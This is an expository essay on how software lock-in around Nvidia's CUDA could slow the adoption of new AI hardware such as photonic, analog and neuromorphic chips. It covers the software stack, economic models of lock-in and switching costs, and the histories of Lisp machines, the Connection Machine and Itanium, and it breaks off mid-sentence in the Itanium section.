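# Software lock-in and the hardware lottery as brakes on new kinds of AI hardware

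## What must change when AI moves to a new kind of chip

Software lock-in keeps users on a product after a better one exists because switching is too difficult. In artificial intelligence (AI), that product is usually Nvidia's graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs began as chips for drawing images on a screen, and Nvidia's are now the leading chips for training and running AI models. Software, model designs and engineers' skills have developed around them for some twenty years, so a company that switches to another kind of chip spends money and time and loses performance. Research has also adapted to GPUs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea.

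Several groups are trying to build computers that work on different physical principles from today's chips. If one of them succeeded, the amount of AI computing that a dollar buys could rise very suddenly. But programmers might need years to rewrite the software that makes such a device useful, and the gain would then reach AI developers slowly and unevenly. It is unclear which of these to expect, even for a device that everyone agrees is better.

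Today's AI chips are digital silicon, in which transistors switch on and off to represent ones and zeros. A photonic computer encodes numbers in light and multiplies them as the light passes through optical parts. An analog in-memory computer stores a model's numbers as the electrical conductance of memory cells. A voltage across each cell produces a current proportional to the voltage times the conductance, and currents on a shared wire add up. A neuromorphic computer uses circuits patterned on nerve cells, which exchange brief pulses and stay mostly idle in between. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists all three among the designs in serious development, but none among those with real deployment so far. The deployed chips it lists are all digital: GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, and the chips of Cerebras and Groq.

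### From a line of Python to the chip

Most of the work in a modern AI model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying the numbers in one table by those in another and adding up the products. Programmers call the general form a GEMM, and according to PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend*, GEMMs take up the majority of a GPU's cycles in a typical language model. In PyTorch, the most popular framework (software for writing models without writing code for a particular chip), an engineer requests one by typing `A @ B`. That line stays the same on any chip, but the software layers beneath it vary a good deal in how much they depend on Nvidia.

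The framework is the layer that depends least on Nvidia. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) follows one operation, a logarithm of summed exponentials, down from Python through what can be more than 20 intermediate function calls. A central dispatcher checks what type of chip holds the data, which number format the data use and whether the program needs gradients for training. It then routes the call to a kernel, a small program tuned to carry out one operation on one type of chip. The path is nearly identical for an ordinary processor and an Nvidia GPU until the last few calls, and most PyTorch operations use the same machinery. A new chipmaker can therefore keep the upper layers, but it must supply the end of the path, including a kernel for every operation that its customers' models use.

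On an Nvidia GPU, matrix multiplications commonly run through cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library of matrix kernels. The PyTorch 2.11 build that the company CloudRift benchmarked, for example, links to it. The library holds many kernels for the same task, because the fastest one depends on the shape of the matrices and the number format. Nvidia's *Introducing Grouped GEMM APIs in cuBLAS and More Performance Updates* explains that Nvidia timed a large number of multiplications on the GPU and used the results to train a recommender system, which picks a kernel each time the library is called. In Nvidia's example, the picks reached 93% of the best available speed. That result depends on years of measurements on one family of chips, none of which carry over to a chip with a different layout.

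Engineers who want more speed can send the model through a compiler, a program that turns model or kernel code into instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch's compiler first works out which sources of kernels can handle the multiplication, then generates a set of candidates, runs them on the chip and keeps the fastest. The candidates differ partly in how they cut the matrices into tiles that fit the fast memory beside the arithmetic units. Nvidia says an exhaustive search, which compiles and times thousands of configurations, can take many hours. To shorten the search, it now supplies PyTorch with a library of ready-made configurations and a performance model that narrows hundreds of them to five before timing starts. The PyTorch team also sets conditions for accepting a new source of kernels, including that it must need little maintenance or the vendor must commit to maintaining it for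 the long term. A start-up with a photonic chip would presumably have to make the same commitment and pay a team to do the maintenance.

The kernels sit on top of the rest of CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform for its GPUs. Nvidia traces CUDA's history to Brook, a programming model that Ian Buck and other researchers presented in 2003. Buck later joined Nvidia and led the launch of CUDA in 2006. CUDA includes a toolkit and a driver, which Nvidia compares to an operating system for the GPU. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit Documentation* lists the toolkit's contents as libraries, debugging and optimisation tools, a compiler and a runtime library, which allocates memory and launches kernels. Nvidia also offers hundreds of further libraries for particular fields, according to *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report.

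A CUDA program can run on Nvidia chips that did not exist when it was built, provided it includes PTX, an intermediate language for Nvidia GPUs. The compiler turns kernel code first into PTX and then into a binary for one generation of chip. Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* explains that a binary built for one major generation will not load on the next, but the driver can translate the stored PTX for the new chip. The old program can then run immediately, though it may run poorly. A talk at the PyTorch Conference (2026) described how existing kernels have difficulty keeping pace with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so users often write new ones by hand. If this happens between two generations from the same company, moving to another company's chip, which has neither the binaries nor the PTX translation, will probably be much harder.

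Nvidia's licence restricts the obvious shortcut, which is to translate existing CUDA programs automatically. The *EULA* (2025) permits developers to use the toolkit only for applications on systems with Nvidia GPUs, and it forbids them to reverse engineer its output to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. Tom's Hardware found the reverse-engineering clause in the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and later versions, and thought it was aimed at translation layers such as ZLUDA, which let CUDA programs run on other companies' chips. Developers keep the rights in their own applications, so the clause as worded restricts the translation of compiled output much more than it restricts a company that rewrites its own source code.

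Large models don't fit on a single chip, so engineers split the matrices across many chips, which have to exchange partial results and add them up. On Nvidia systems, a library named NCCL handles this, and Nvidia describes it as optimised for its own GPUs and networking. According to *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the library runs its communication channels as CUDA programs on the GPU's own processors and selects among three protocols according to message size, GPU architecture and the wiring between the chips. The first protocol comes near the peak bandwidth of the links but takes about 6 microseconds per hop. The second takes about 1 microsecond but gets only 25–50% of the bandwidth. The third reaches about 95% at 2 microseconds, but it needs hardware that never splits or reorders a 128-byte write, and NCCL switches it off where the hardware cannot guarantee this.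 NCCL is open source, so a rival chipmaker can read all of the code, but it still has to make these choices again for its own links.

### Peak and delivered compute

A chip's advertised peak is the number of operations per second it could perform if its arithmetic units never waited. Delivered compute is the number of useful operations it performs on a real workload. Compute per dollar is delivered compute divided by the full cost of buying and running the hardware, and the advertised peak can be a poor guide to this figure.

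A chip with a higher peak speed can take longer to finish a job if its software is immature. Suppose an established chip has a peak of 100 trillion operations per second and a job requires 6,000 trillion operations. The chip spends 60 seconds on arithmetic and another 60 waiting for data from memory and from other chips, so the job takes 120 seconds. A new chip with three times the peak does the arithmetic in 20 seconds, but it waits 130 seconds for data because its kernels and communication software are immature, so the job takes 150 seconds.

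| | Peak (trillion operations per second) | Arithmetic | Waiting | Total | Delivered (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established chip | 100 | 60 s | 60 s | 120 s | 50 |
| New chip, first software | 300 | 20 s | 130 s | 150 s | 40 |
| New chip, tuned software | 300 | 20 s | 60 s | 80 s | 75 |

If the two chips cost the same to buy and run, the new one at first yields a fifth less compute per dollar than the older one. Tuning the software until the new chip waits no longer than the older one raises its compute per dollar to 1.5 times the older chip's. The waiting time would have to fall to 20 seconds to reach the full factor of three, and at some point the memory hardware prevents programmers from reducing it further.

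How long a chip's arithmetic units wait for data depends on the task. Peake points out that a language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token requires a full pass over every weight in the model. The chip then spends its time moving numbers, so extra arithmetic units help little, although serving many users at once recovers part of the loss. In training, thousands of tokens share each reading of the weights, so arithmetic is the limit. A new kind of chip that only made multiplication more efficient would therefore help training more than text generation. Analog in-memory designs are attractive partly because the weights do not have to move.

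Differences of this size turn up on real chips. AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX*, a post about the company's own hardware, measured the code that PyTorch's compiler produced for one multiplication and the steps after it. The code ran at 200 trillion operations per second with one matrix dimension at 256, and at 414 trillion with that dimension at 1,024. CloudRift's *Surfacing a 60% performance bug in cuBLAS* describes a hand-written kernel that ran 50–60% faster than Nvidia's library on an Nvidia RTX 5090, in a mode that runs many multiplications together. This result comes from one company's blog and covers one card, but it suggests that even the most mature software leaves speed unused.

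A faster kernel does not necessarily speed up the whole model by the same amount. In PyTorch's tests using a common 16-bit format, the newest kernels tested ran up to 1.73 times as fast as the best existing ones when measured in isolation, but the largest cut in response time for a whole model was 6.5%.

### What would count as a jump

A discontinuity is a jump in a measure, and its size is the number of years the jump would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The definition comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, whose *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. In it, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts treats anything above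 ten years as substantial.

Whether a new technology counts as a leap can depend on the measure. AI Impacts estimates that nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They brought no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on that is weak. A new computing device could likewise set a record by a wide margin in operations per second, or per unit of energy, without a comparable jump in compute per dollar.

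Software lock-in could delay a jump in compute per dollar or flatten it. Suppose that compute per dollar doubles every two years. An eightfold gain overnight would equal six years of progress, and a 32-fold gain would equal ten. If every user waited two years and then switched at once, the jump would come late but at full size. Lock-in would flatten the jump only if some users and workloads moved years ahead of others. For example, if the eightfold gain arrived gradually over six years, on top of the old trend, compute per dollar would double every year during that time, which is a remarkable pace but not a jump.

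### Between a better device and its use

After a device has proved superior, four things still have to happen. It must run useful models, which requires kernels, a compiler, a driver and software to connect multiple chips. Engineers must tune that software until delivered compute comes close to what the hardware allows. Buyers must order the device. Factories must make it in volume, along with the memory and networking it needs, while someone finds buildings and electricity for it.

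Lock-in directly slows the work of getting models to run on a new chip and tuning them. This in turn delays orders, since a buyer will want to see its own models run fast before it commits much money. Lock-in doesn't directly affect how quickly a factory is built, so the total delay it causes depends on how much the stages overlap. Suppose tuning takes eighteen months and building a production line takes three years. If both start on the same day, the software adds nothing to the wait. But if the manufacturer won't build without orders, and buyers won't order without tuned software, construction can't start until tuning is finished, and the wait is four and a half years.

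People disagree mostly about which stage is the slow one. Many in the industry expect lock-in to delay any newcomer. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* gives the usual reasons: companies have built millions of lines of code and working routines on CUDA, and Amazon once described CUDA in its own documents as a major roadblock to the adoption of its in-house chips. Nvidia (2026) adds in its sustainability report that it keeps delivering library and compiler improvements to GPUs that customers already own. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this, but if it is right, a rival has to overtake software that is still getting faster.

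Others believe that a large advantage, a few rich buyers or AI coding agents will overcome the obstacle. Rich buyers could help because the cost of porting, the work of adapting software to another type of chip, is largely fixed and can be spread over many chips. If porting cost $50 million, for example, a buyer of a thousand chips would pay $50,000 per chip, while a buyer of a million would pay $50. The Next Web relays a claim by Jeremy Nixon, founder of the start-up Infinity, that his team used coding agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company D-Matrix in about 10 hours. The article gives no figure for how fast the resulting software ran. Chris Lattner, whose company Modular builds software for many kinds of chip, finds the excitement "very overblown" because he considers writing code the small part of the job and tuning it for production the hard part. Bing Xu, who sold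 a chip-software company to Nvidia, considers verification the biggest bottleneck. All three have a stake in the dispute, and Lattner's objection concerns tuning, which comes after the stage Nixon describes.

The remaining view is that manufacturing and power are the real limits. If chip factories already sell all they can make and data centres cannot get more electricity, porting software faster mainly changes which chips are installed. A device that needed much less energy per operation would ease the power limit, but it might tighten the manufacturing limit. A new physical way of computing may need materials and production lines that do not yet exist at scale, and its software could be ready before those lines are built.

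## Economic theory of lock-in and switching

In the 1980s, economists began to model lock-in, using typewriters and car engines as examples. They asked whether a market would leave a widely used product for a better one if part of the product's value came from how many people already used it. Their answers depend on how much better the new product is, who pays for the switch and whether buyers can wait for each other.

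### How an early lead becomes permanent

A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more attractive to the next. CUDA fits this description, because companies that write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs add to a stock of code, bug fixes and trained engineers that later buyers can draw on. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur concluded that when such technologies compete, chance events can commit an economy to one that may not be the most efficient, and that the outcome is hard to reverse with ordinary taxes and subsidies. He had already set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

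In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time. Each picks whichever technology pays better on that day and keeps it from then on. Half of the buyers lean towards A and half towards B, but the payoff also grows with the number of earlier adopters, nA and nB:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Starting preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer who leans towards A | a₁ + g × nA | b₁ + g × nB | a₁ is larger than b₁ |
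| Buyer who leans towards B | a₂ + h × nA | b₂ + h × nB | b₂ is larger than a₂ |

Each earlier adopter of a technology raises its payoff by g for buyers who lean towards A and by h for buyers who lean towards B. The first group chooses B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a₁ − b₁)/g, and the second chooses A once A's lead exceeds (b₂ − a₂)/h.

The two types of buyer arrive in random order, so A's lead at first rises and falls at random. Once the lead crosses one of the two thresholds, every later buyer chooses the technology that is ahead, which widens its lead. This process is called a random walk with absorbing barriers. One technology eventually takes the whole market, but nobody can tell beforehand which one.

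Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff, and that half of the buyers initially prefer A by 2 while the other half prefer B by 1. A captures the market once it is more than 10 adopters ahead, while B has to be more than 20 ahead. A therefore captures the market about two times in three, and B does so the rest of the time, even though the average buyer would have been better off with A.

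Two competing technologies share the market if each becomes less attractive as more people use it, because buyers keep turning to whichever is behind. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Technologies can also share the market if the benefits of further adoption level off. Wider use of an AI chip could make it both more and less attractive, since more users improve the software but also compete for the same memory and factory capacity.

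Under increasing returns, a better device that arrives late can win buyers only if it offers more than the leader's accumulated advantage. If A is 1,000 adopters ahead in the example above, that lead is worth 100, and a small subsidy to B would not change buyers' choices. But if B's own payoff rose by 150, every new buyer would choose it immediately.

The model is only a rough guide to AI chips. Arthur considered two new technologies, whereas one of the rivals in AI chips is already established. He also assumed that buyers cannot wait and that nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can cut prices to win users. He described a closer case, which he thought was the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN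 and the narrow gauge of British railways.

### QWERTY and who pays for the switch

The best-known example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes settled on the QWERTY layout in 1873 because it kept the typing bars from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, but the layout stayed. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave three reasons why it stayed. The machine and the typist's skill had to match, offices found QWERTY machines more useful as more typists learned the layout, and typists could not easily recover the effort of learning it. All three have counterparts in AI, where kernels must match the chip, engineers learn the most common platform, and code tuned for one chip is of little use on another.

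Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the example itself, finding virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, the Dvorak layout of 1932. August Dvorak, who invented the layout, had reported very good results from a US Navy study in 1944. According to his figures, given on the web page *The Dvorak Keyboard*, fourteen typists needed an average of 52 hours of retraining to reach their old QWERTY speeds. *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a later, more careful test that Earle Strong ran for the US government. His typists took 100 hours to recover their speed. He then trained them further alongside a matched group using QWERTY and found no benefit from the Dvorak layout.

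So QWERTY is weak evidence that markets get stuck with bad products, though it may still be a good example of an outcome that depended on history. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to test the story and agreed with David and Arthur that particular historical circumstances shaped the layout. Kay's *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) described QWERTY and its foreign variants as highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. These findings are compatible, because a historical accident can produce a good design.

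The more general objection is that somebody could make money by ending lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), distinguished three situations. In the first, an early choice lasts but does no harm. In the second, people regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew when they made it. In the third, they stay with a worse product although they know of a better one and could profitably move to it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought the third situation required "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions".

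Suppose a new chip would save a thousand companies $500 million in total, and rewriting all their software would cost $300 million. The chip's owner could pay for the rewriting and recover the cost through the price of the chip, leaving $200 million in savings for the owner and its customers to share. The owner could also lend machines to the first buyers or promise to take them back if the software did not work well enough.

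Some experimental evidence supports this view. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used laboratory markets to test whether participants would stay with an inferior product, and found no case of it. But the participants did not have twenty years of code to rewrite, so the study is better evidence about people's ability to coordinate than about the difficulty of porting software.

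Arthur argued that too few people explore a promising technology while it is immature, because later users benefit from the work of the first ones but have no way to pay them for it. He considered giving pioneers a right to compensation, but latecomers would work around a right that covered only one narrow design, and a right that covered a whole technology would stop others from exploring it. A company that wrote the first good compiler for photonic chips would face the same problem, because rivals could learn from its methods without paying for the failed attempts behind them.

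Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is probably stronger for AI chips than for keyboards. A new device would have an owner with a reason to pay for the switch, and if everyone agreed that the device was better, ignorance could not explain why buyers stayed away. But the owner might be a start-up without $300 million to spend. Even a rich owner needs time to write and tune the software, so a profitable switch can still be slow.

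### Waiting for others to move

Companies may all prefer a new chip and still stay with the old one because none of them wants to switch first. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this excess inertia. It can arise when users have to switch gradually and the early ones suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else.

Companies that share software can stay on an old chip even when all of them would gain from moving to a new one together. Suppose there are ten such companies. The old chip is worth 3 to each company, plus 1 for every other company using it, so each gets 12 while all ten stay. The new chip is worth 6, plus 1 for every other user, so each would get 15 if all ten moved. But a company that moved alone would get only 6, so each waits. If the new chip were worth 13 by itself, a company would gain by moving even if no others did.

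Farrell and Saloner also described the opposite problem, excess momentum, in which a market switches too readily. New companies with no old code might choose the new chip for a small gain. Companies that had built everything on the old chip would lose the shared libraries and the supply of trained engineers. The newcomers don't bear that loss, so the market can switch even when the total loss exceeds the total gain. In AI this could happen if the largest buyers left GPUs and maintenance of the common software suffered for everyone else.

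An established seller can influence which of these happens. If it briefly cuts its price while a rival is seeking its first users, the rival may never attract enough to survive. It can also announce its next product early, so that buyers wait for it instead of trying the rival's. Nvidia can do both, and its high profit margins mean it can afford a long price cut.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) surveyed research on switching costs and network effects and concluded that switching costs usually weaken competition, although firms may compete hard for customers before the customers commit. Switching costs can help a small entrant, because an established seller may choose to keep charging its existing customers a high price rather than fight for every new one. But they discourage large-scale entry, because they make those existing customers much harder to win over. The maker of a new AI chip would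 therefore find it easier to start with new companies and new kinds of work than with laboratories that have large amounts of CUDA code.

Farrell and Klemperer also discuss splintering, in which users leave one standard but fail to agree on another. If several new computing paradigms mature at about the same time, buyers who all want to leave GPUs might split among photonic, analog and neuromorphic devices, and none of the three would then attract enough programmers to build good software quickly.

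### When users leave a general-purpose chip

The models so far assume that only the number of users of the established product changes. But chips improve every year, and a buyer who switches to a specialised chip gives up later improvements to the general one. Thompson and Spanuth (2018) built their model around this trade-off in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. They compared universal processors, which can run almost any program, with specialised ones, which do fewer things faster. They counted GPUs as specialised chips, but the same reasoning applies to a new device that competes with GPUs.

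A specialised chip costs more because fewer buyers share the cost of designing it. For the price of one, a user could buy a series of universal chips, each better than the last. Let λ be the yearly improvement of universal chips and L the number of years that the series would last. The specialised chip does more work for the money if its initial speed-up is at least

((1 + λ)^L − 1) / (L × ln(1 + λ)).

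This expression is the average performance of the universal chips over the L years, compared with the first of them. L itself depends on how many specialised chips the maker sells:

L = (m/2) × (1 + fixed cost / (c × N)).

Here m is the number of years a user keeps a universal chip, c is the cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, c at $50 and the fixed cost at $30 million. They then calculated how many specialised chips would justify the investment at the rates of progress seen in 2000–2004 and 2008–2013.

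| Speed-up from specialising | Chips needed if universal chips improve by 48% a year | Chips needed if they improve by 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

After progress in universal chips slowed, a specialised design with a market of about 80,000 chips had to be only twice as fast to be economically viable, rather than a hundred times as fast. This helps to explain why specialised chips then became more common. If GPU performance per dollar doubled every two years, it would improve by 41% a year, close to the rate that made specialising difficult.

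The results for the smallest volumes in the table need some caution. When the design cost is spread over only 15,000 chips, each specialised chip costs about $2,050, compared with $100 for a universal one. The formula then assumes that the buyer uses the specialised chip for 82 years, the time it would take to go through twenty universal chips. At a million chips the period is 3.2 years, which is realistic.

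These figures exclude the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth put at $11 a line. Rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million, and rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office, with 45 million lines, would add about $500 million. This cost discourages users from leaving the universal chip, and also from leaving the specialised chip once they have moved to it. A new device that drew users away from GPUs would therefore create some lock-in of its own.

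Thompson and Spanuth expected the move away from universal chips to reinforce itself. Sales of these chips fund the next generation, so when users leave, progress slows and more users have a reason to leave. They predicted that applications would split into a "fast lane" with chips built for them and a "slow lane" that stays on universal chips.

### A switching rule for one buyer

A buyer deciding whether to move has to weigh the savings from the new device against the cost of porting. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes on the subject, gives the general condition: users stay with the old technology unless the present value of the gain exceeds the switching cost. For AI chips, the calculation needs six quantities:

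- S is what the buyer spends on computing each year.
- r is the new device's compute per dollar when fully tuned, as a multiple of the old chip's.
- e is the fraction of that performance which the ported software reaches.
- F is the cost of porting.
- d is the number of years the port takes.
- T is the number of years over which the buyer counts the savings.

After the port, the new device delivers er times as much compute per dollar, so the same work costs S/(er) a year. The buyer saves S(1 − 1/(er)) a year, but only for the T − d years that remain. Switching pays if

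S × (1 − 1/(er)) × (T − d) > F.

Suppose a new device gives three times the old chip's compute per dollar when fully tuned, but ported software reaches only half of that, or 1.5 times. Porting costs $50 million and takes one year, and the buyer looks three years ahead, so the port cuts the buyer's compute bill by a third for two years. A buyer that spends $10 million a year would save about $6.7 million, which doesn't cover the cost of porting, while one that spends $10 billion a year would save about $6.7 billion. Switching saves money overall only for buyers that spend more than $75 million a year. If the ported software gave less compute per dollar than the old chip, no buyer would switch, however much it spent.

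A much better device lowers the dividing line less than one might expect:

| Device when fully tuned (r) | Fraction reached (e) | Gain after porting (er) | Yearly spending above which switching pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | None |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | $75 million |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | $37.5 million |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | $31 million |
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | $25.5 million |

A buyer's savings from switching can't exceed what it already spends on computing. A buyer that spends less than $25 million a year therefore could not recover the $50 million cost of porting its software within two years, even if computing on the new device were free.

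This limit applies to buyers who want the same amount of computing for less money. Many AI companies would instead spend the same money and do more computing. If a buyer values the extra computing at the old price, its gain becomes S(er − 1)(T − d), and the $10 million buyer should switch once er exceeds 3.5. The old price probably overstates the value of the extra computing, since a company does its most useful computing first. But a buyer whose products improve with more computing has a much stronger reason to switch than the savings alone would give it.

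Delay can eliminate the gain from switching. If the port takes two years instead of one, the dividing line in the first example doubles to $150 million. The rule also assumes that the old chip does not improve. If GPUs doubled their compute per dollar every two years and the new device did not improve, its 1.5-fold advantage would disappear in about 14 months, leaving only about two months of benefit after a one-year port.

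Risk also raises the threshold. If the port has an even chance of failing completely, the expected savings halve and the threshold again becomes $150 million. The device's maker might also go out of business and leave the buyer with software that runs on nothing else. But a buyer can port one large, stable workload first, learn what value of e it reaches, and then decide about the rest.

Even a buyer that passes the test can gain more by waiting than by switching now. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year. Porting now costs $50 million and saves about $67 million, for a gain of about $17 million. Suppose instead that it waits a year while others write the kernels, and can then finish the port for $10 million in almost no time. It gets the same two years of savings and gains about $57 million. But if every company waits for this reason, nobody writes the kernels. Excess inertia can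 arise this way among buyers who would all profit from moving.

Buyers whose savings wouldn't cover a port on their own could share the cost of one. Eight buyers that each spend $10 million a year would together save about $53 million, just enough to pay for one port that served them all. A chipmaker or cloud company could build the port once and sell it to all eight, provided they ran similar models and gave up nearly all of their savings to pay for it.

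## Processors that were strong on paper and failed

The switching rule takes a new device's advantage as given. But several processors of the past forty years had a large advantage on paper, needed new software to deliver it, and disappeared from the market. People often blame the software, but each failure has other possible causes, including a high price, late delivery and ordinary chips that improved faster.

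### Lisp machines

Lisp was the leading programming language of AI research for decades. A Lisp program doesn't declare in advance whether a value is a number, a piece of text or a list, so an ordinary processor loses time checking each value's type. In the 1970s engineers at MIT built a computer that did this checking in hardware, and in 1980 some of them founded a company, Symbolics, to sell it. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington, 1991) explains that every word in the machine's memory had a tag showing its data type, and that the processor's instructions closely matched the operations of the language.

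Symbolics' chief executive, Russell Noftsker, claimed that programmers were ten times as productive on the company's machines, and that passing a message between two parts of a program took 3.5 microseconds, compared with 1,000 on a traditional computer. *Symbolics, Inc*, an MIT case study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports both claims. It adds that a Symbolics machine cost perhaps five times as much as one from DEC, a large computer maker, and was not significantly faster on programs in languages other than Lisp.

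Symbolics had excellent software of its own, including an operating system written entirely in Lisp, but it lacked software from other companies. Dan Weinreb, one of its founders, distinguishes in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* between customers who wrote programs on the machines and customers who only wanted to run programs written by others. The company sold well to programmers, but only one software company, ICAD, ever made a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines. Most customers who didn't write their own programs wanted a computer that could also run the growing number of programs for Unix, an operating system that many manufacturers shared.

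Meanwhile ordinary computers became good at Lisp. In *Performance of Two Common Lisp Programs On Several Systems* (1989), Richard Acuff of Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, or KSL, timed 22 Lisp systems, without expert tuning. One of his tests was Soar, a problem-solving program of about 10,000 lines:

| System | Compiling | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Explorer II Plus (Lisp machine) | 78 s | 62 s | 140 s |
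| Sun 4/260 (general workstation) | 307 s | 58 s | 365 s |
| Symbolics 3645 (Lisp machine) | 252 s | 193 s | 445 s |
| Compaq 386 (personal computer) | 386 s | 126 s | 512 s |

The Sun ran Soar slightly faster than the best Lisp machine and more than three times as fast as the Symbolics, so somebody who only ran Soar had no reason to buy a Lisp machine. But a programmer who recompiled before every run would have finished much sooner on the Texas Instruments machine. The results also depended on the program, and the Explorer II beat the Suns on Acuff's other test. Acuff could not explain why the Symbolics machines were slower than he had expected. Withington, who worked for Symbolics, maintained in 1991 that Lisp machines still matched or beat the latest ordinary processors at running Lisp.

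Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Graylin and colleagues blame its management. The engineers designed their own monitors and laser printers, and for years customers could not buy the software without an expensive machine. Weinreb also mentions long leases on offices the company didn't need, and a collapse of interest in AI around 1988. But poor management at Symbolics doesn't explain why Texas Instruments, a much larger company, gave up Lisp machines in 1991. Withington's explanation applies to both companies: so few people bought Lisp machines that their makers could not afford the newest chip technology and stayed a few generations behind.

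### The Connection Machine

Thinking Machines, a company founded on the ideas of the MIT researcher Danny Hillis, tried to gain speed by using many very simple processors. According to *The Connection Machine CM-2*, the company's 1987 model had 65,536 processors that each handled one bit at a time, 2,048 floating-point chips, and a peak speed of 32 billion operations per second. All the processors carried out the same instruction on different data. In the *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987), the company claimed that in the best cases running time would fall in proportion to the number of data elements.

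Programmers had to learn this style, called data parallelism, but they don't seem to have found it especially hard. *The Thinking Machines Corp. CM-2* records that the company supplied versions of Fortran, C and Lisp for it. *An Assessment of the Connection Machine* (1990) concluded that the machine was a breakthrough and that data parallelism was much easier than programming each processor separately. The researcher who wrote it had funding from NASA, the US defence research agency DARPA or both, and DARPA had also backed the machine, so this wasn't an entirely disinterested view.

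*Connection Machine*, a web history, explains that Thinking Machines abandoned its custom processors because commercial microprocessors were gaining speed much faster than custom hardware could. Its next model, the CM-5, used standard microprocessors but kept the programming model that the custom chip had inspired. The company's *CM-5 Software Summary* (1993) still lists the same three languages.

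A CM-5 with 1,024 processors at Los Alamos performed 59.7 billion operations per second on Linpack, a standard test, and ranked first among the world's supercomputers in June 1993, according to *The Rise of Massively Parallel Processing (MPP)*. It soon lost the lead. A smaller CM-5 delivered 15.1 billion operations per second, 46% of its peak of 32.8 billion. According to TOP500's *CM-5/256*, this machine fell from 12th in the world in November 1993 to 46th in June 1995 with the same score.

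Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, attributes this to the end of its DARPA funding. According to *Thinking Machines Corporation* (2019), DARPA and the US Department of Energy cut their purchases in 1991 amid complaints that they favoured the company over its rivals. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, rejects funding cuts as the explanation and argues that the company wasted an early lead in a promising market. A newspaper article, *Thinking Machines* (1990), had warned while the company's sales were still growing by 50% a year that rivals using standard microprocessors would see their costs fall and their performance rise. All three explanations may be right, and none requires the software to have been bad. A company that depended on government buyers had little protection once those buyers could get similar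 speed elsewhere.

### Itanium

Software is a more plausible cause of failure in Itanium's case. *Itanium (IA-64), an Obituary*, a blog post, dates the project to 1994, when Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Intel began working together on a new 64-bit processor. An ordinary high-performance processor selects which instructions to carry out at the same time while a program is running. Itanium's designers moved this task to the compiler, which had to find independent instructions in advance and group them. The first model could start six instructions per clock cycle if the compiler found six that could run together.

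Compilers often can't work out the best order for instructions, because it depends on things that nobody knows until the program runs. For example, a program may load a number from memory and then add something to it. If the number is already in the fast memory on the chip, it arrives within a few cycles, but otherwise it may take a hundred or more. An ordinary processor can carry on with later instructions that don't need the number. Itanium followed the compiler's order, so it stopped at the first instruction that needed the number.

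A processor running six instructions per cycle at 800 megahertz would carry out 4.8 billion instructions per second. If the compiler could fill only 1.5 of the six instruction slots on average, the chip would carry out 1.2 billion. A rival averaging one instruction per cycle at 1,700 megahertz would carry out 1.7 billion, even though its design looks less impressive.

Itanium reached the market in May 2001 after three years of delays. According to OSnews' *The Itanic saga*, 32-bit chips with Intel's older x86 design beat it on most workloads. In 2000 the market research firm IDC forecast that Itanium servers would bring in about $28 billion in 2004. Computable's *Verkoop Itanium-servers ver beneden peil* (2005) gives the actual figure as $1.5 billion, from 33,623 servers. EE Journal reported in 2011 that sales had never come close to expectations and that 95% of the chips were by then going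 to HP.

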